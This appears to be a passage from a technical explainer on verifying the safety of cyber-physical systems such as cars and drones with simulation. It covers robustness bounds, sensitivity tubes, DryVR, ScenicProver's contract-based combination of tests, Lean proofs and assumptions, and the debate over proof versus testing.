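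If a simulation model does not match the real machine, a counterexample found in the model may be a false alarm, and a proof about the model may not hold for the machine. Engineers can check a counterexample by repeating it on the machine, so a false alarm mainly wastes time. A proof covers all trajectories, which are too many to test, so the first sign of a flawed model may be an accident.

### When simulation becomes a proof

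A simulated run normally settles only one input. It can settle a whole neighborhood if engineers know how quickly robustness can change. Suppose they scale every input to lie between 0 and 1 and know that

$$|\rho(u) - \rho(u')| \le L\,\lVert u - u' \rVert$$

where the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one of their values. If a run has robustness $r$, no input within a distance of $r/L$ can have negative robustness. With $r = 0.5$ and $L = 10$, this distance is 0.05, so the run clears a cube with sides of 0.1. If every run has at least this robustness, ten evenly spaced runs cover one dimension and 100 cover two. An input space with ten dimensions, like that of AT1, takes ten billion runs, or more than 300 years at one second each. (AT1 itself has a violation, so no number of runs could prove it.)

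Donzé and Maler, in *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, give the general formula. However well engineers place $N$ runs in $n$ dimensions, some input is at least

$$\frac{1}{2\,\lfloor N^{1/n} \rfloor}$$

away from the nearest run, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,500 runs in ten dimensions, this distance is 0.25. With $L = 10$, evenly spaced runs would therefore need a robustness of at least 2.5 to amount to a proof.

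A wide safety margin reduces the number of simulations needed, because each run proves a larger neighborhood of inputs safe. *Temporal logic verification using simulation* emphasizes this advantage. With $L = 10$, a single run in the middle of the input space would verify the whole space if its robustness were 5.

Donzé and Maler's method uses tubes around trajectories instead of a single value of $L$. For each simulated trajectory, it computes a sensitivity matrix $s(t)$, which describes how a small change in the initial state affects the state at time $t$. Trajectories that start within $\epsilon$ of the simulated one stay within about $\lVert s(t) \rVert\,\epsilon$ of it. If this tube avoids all bad states, the method counts the whole neighborhood as safe. If only the edge of the tube touches a bad state, the method simulates more runs nearby. It returns "uncertain" if the tubes become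 narrower than a chosen tolerance and still touch bad states.

One test used a system with 50 variables, two of which had uncertain starting values. One variable had to stay on the safe side of a limit. With the limit at 2.6, the method proved the system safe using a single trajectory. With the limit at 2.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, it returned "uncertain" after 25 trajectories. With the same limit and a tolerance of 0.01, it found a counterexample after 63 trajectories.

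This system was linear, which makes the tubes exact. For nonlinear systems, the width can be wrong by up to $M\epsilon^2$, and Donzé and Maler had no way to calculate the constant $M$. They therefore state that their results for two nonlinear oscillator circuits are not yet formal proofs.

### Bounds from equations and from data

Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, use the system's equations to calculate a guaranteed bound on the distance between two trajectories, which they call a discrepancy function. The simplest such bound grows exponentially with time, even when the trajectories approach each other. For the system $\dot x = -x$, two trajectories that start 1 apart are about 0.00005 apart after 10 seconds, but the simple bound is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Their method instead calculates how quickly neighboring trajectories can separate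 or converge during each short stretch of a simulation. In this example, it would give the exact distance.

The method also uses validated simulations, which compute a small region guaranteed to contain the true state, so numerical errors cannot invalidate the proof. Its "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are always correct, and it always reaches one if the system is unsafe or is safe with some margin.

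The tool C2E2 applies this approach to nonlinear systems with discrete modes, as *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission* (2017) describes. Reaching a verdict can still take too long in practice. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) notes that if the bound is too cautious, the tool may keep adding simulations without reaching a verdict.

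#### DryVR

Many simulators have no equations that a tool can analyze. For these, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, learn the bound from simulations. Their tool, DryVR, needs to know which mode switches are possible and when, but treats the motion within each mode as a black box. It assumes a bound of the form

$$|x_1(t) - x_2(t)| \le |x_1(0) - x_2(0)|\,K e^{\gamma t}$$

Taking logarithms turns an exponential bound on the separation between trajectories into a straight line. DryVR plots the logarithm of how far pairs of simulated trajectories have separated at different times and fits a low line that lies above all the points.

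According to Fan and colleagues, $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ random points are enough to find a line that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, fails for less than a share $\varepsilon$ of all points. For a share of 1% and a confidence of 99%, this gives 461 points. The calculation treats the line as if DryVR had chosen it before seeing the points. Because DryVR fits two numbers to the data, it would need about 660 independent points, and points from the same trajectory are not independent.

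The bounds learned from more than 20 training trajectories held for over 99.9% of the points in 1,000 new trajectories. DryVR verified an overtaking maneuver in about three and a half minutes when the cars started 13 to 17 units apart, and it found a counterexample when they started closer together.

DryVR's verdicts are correct if the learned bound is correct, but the bound has only statistical support. The few points where the bound is wrong could be those where trajectories suddenly separate, which is where a rare system failure is most likely to go undetected.

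### Mode switches and an unknown L

Discrete modes can make robustness change quickly. Suppose a gearbox shifts up at 20 miles per hour. If the car is gaining 2 miles per hour each second, a car that is 1 mile per hour slower shifts half a second later. If it is gaining only 0.1 miles per hour each second, the delay is 10 seconds. If the speed peaks at exactly 20, a slightly slower car never shifts, so two almost identical inputs can produce very different trajectories.

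Donzé and Maler give a formula for how sensitivity jumps at a mode switch. The formula divides by the rate at which the trajectory crosses the switching boundary, so it fails when the trajectory only touches the boundary. They consider such cases very rare and exclude them by assumption, but a proof has to cover every input.

Estimating $L$ from past simulations is also risky. The two-input model of Lidén Eddeland and colleagues, for example, fails on 1% of its inputs, all in one corner of the input space. Outside this corner, its robustness is never below 4, and $L = 16$ is a correct bound on how quickly it changes. At the edge of the corner, robustness drops abruptly. Four runs, one in the middle of each quarter of the input space, would miss this drop, and with $L = 16$ they would appear to prove the model safe.

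### ScenicProver: combining tests, proofs and assumptions

Engineers can divide a machine into components and use a different method for each, instead of proving or testing the whole machine. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, built on Scenic. The user writes a contract for each component, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. For example, if the car ahead is at least 1.8 meters wide, the radar measures its distance to within 0.1 meters. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption does not.

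ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence, each of which gives a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds:

- **Tests.** The tool simulates a fixed number of independent runs from a Scenic program and calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound.
- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A valid proof gives a probability of 1. The component's code has to be simple, with arithmetic but no loops.
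- **Assumptions.** The user enters a probability and a confidence level, based for instance on a manufacturer's specification.

The tool then combines the contracts. If one holds with probability at least $p_1$ at confidence $c_1$, and another with $p_2$ at $c_2$, both hold together with probability at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1 \quad \text{at confidence} \quad c_1 c_2$$

This formula holds whether the two components fail in the same runs or in different ones. But it assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which may not be true if they come from the same simulations. A confidence of $c_1 + c_2 - 1$ is valid even without independence. For two values of 99.9%, both formulas give 99.8%.

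Another rule, called weak merge, applies when a contract is proved for some conditions but not others. If a proof covers a share $q$ of the scenes and tests give a bound of $p$ for the rest, the combined bound is $q + (1-q)\,p$. When the starting scene shows that the proof applies, the tool can count the run as a pass without simulating it.

#### The braking and drone studies

In the first study, a car with automatic emergency braking must stay more than 5 meters behind the car ahead. The braking system measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The researchers assumed that the radar is accurate for wide cars and the laser is accurate in clear weather. When both are accurate to within 0.1 meters, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. A Lean proof therefore covers scenes with a wide car ahead in clear weather, which make up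 35% of all scenes. Another Lean proof shows that the controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. The researchers assumed a 99% probability that full braking slows the car as expected.

In the second study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 meter from the wall and the ground, and move closer when it is too far away. The researchers assumed accurate position estimates and reliable steering in light wind with good satellite reception. Together with Lean proofs about the drone's control software, these assumptions covered 53% of the scenes.

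Each method had eight hours of simulation. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on the probability that a run meets the requirement.

| Study and method | Simulated runs | Runs with a violation | Lower bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, testing all conditions | 4,153 | 220 | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Braking, with sensor guarantees | 4,177 | 197 | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone, testing all conditions | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% | 99.9% |
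| Drone, with guarantees and proofs | 1,738 | 0 | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the drone, neither method found a violation, so the upper bound on the failure probability depends only on the number of runs. The second method added 1,980 runs that needed no simulation, which lowered the bound from 0.39% to 0.19%.

The braking comparison is less convincing. Both methods tested only the distance measurement and then used the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes, although Vin and colleagues describe the baseline as testing the whole system.

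The braking results also appear inconsistent. Where the guarantees don't apply, 94.6% of the valid runs passed. If every run passed in the 35% of scenes where they do apply, the overall rate should be about 96.5%. But only 93.9% passed in tests across all conditions, and the gap is far too large to be chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes fail where the study assumes they are accurate, or the two sets of tests may have differed in some other way. With a pass rate of 96.5%, testing alone would have given a bound of about 94.4%, almost the same as the combined method, so most of that method's reported gain seems to come from this inconsistency.

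Vin and colleagues caution that their test results hold only for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Their simulations are also simple. The braking study represents the camera and its neural network by adding random noise to the true distance, so it does not test the method on the errors a real network makes.

Engineers who change one component need new evidence only for that component. Writing proofs is also becoming easier. The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the braking study by hand, which took significant time, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates each statement to be proved from the contracts, and Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot produce a false theorem. The contracts can still fail to express what the engineer meant.

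### Dividing the work

Engineers commonly start with falsification, because a single counterexample shows that a proof is impossible until they fix the fault. DryVR automates this order by first simulating some random runs and starting its verification algorithm only if none of them is unsafe. *REAFFIRM* (2019) presents a tool that repairs designs too complex to verify, using Breach to find their faults.

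Engineers can next verify the components that are small enough for proof. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan report that verification has had more early success with neural networks for control than for perception, mainly because control networks are much smaller. For perception, they consider falsification more practical at present, although it still takes far too many simulations. Engineers can then test the remaining components, and the whole machine, with random runs that support a statistical bound.

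Proof and search can also help each other. Ratschan and Smaus (2009) alternate between the two. Their verification method builds a simplified version of the system, which also helps estimate whether a simulation is approaching an unsafe state. When Donzé and Maler's method is inconclusive, it returns a list of uncertain starting points from which a falsification tool could begin its search.

Simulations can also help construct a proof. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe a study that used simulations of a neural-network controller to find a candidate barrier certificate, a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. The solver dReal then proved that the candidate was valid. The simulations only had to produce a good guess because the solver's proof established that the system was safe.

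### The debate over proof and testing

The case for requiring proof is strongest for rare, catastrophic failures. Dang, Maler and colleagues discuss a search method that would come arbitrarily close to every reachable state if it ran forever. They note that after a finite number of steps, it shows only whether one of the simulated trajectories violates the requirement. Random tests can support a statistical bound on the failure rate, but a very low bound takes billions of runs. A proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones without requiring those runs.

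The opposing argument is that engineers can rarely prove anything about the machine they build. Fan and colleagues describe real control systems as a mix of simulation code, equations, diagrams and lookup tables, and say that extracting a clean mathematical model from this mix is usually infeasible. Earlier proofs for an engine controller, one of their test problems, covered only a simplified version. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* gives up formal guarantees to be able to test systems with large neural networks.

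A proof about a simplified model can mislead people who treat it as a proof about the machine. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model omits something that makes the machine dangerous, the proof alone cannot justify a claim that the risk is one in a billion. Simulated tests have the same weakness, because a simulator is also a model and can omit the same things. Unlike the proof, though, they can use the actual software, including a large neural network.

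How useful a proof is therefore depends on the component. For a short piece of control code, the mathematical model can match the program exactly, so a proof rules out even very rare errors in its logic. No such model exists for pedestrians or camera images, so a proof that involves them must rely on assumptions. These assumptions can limit the final result more than the proofs improve it. In the braking study, the 99% assumption about the brakes keeps the overall bound at or below 99%, even if engineers prove everything else.
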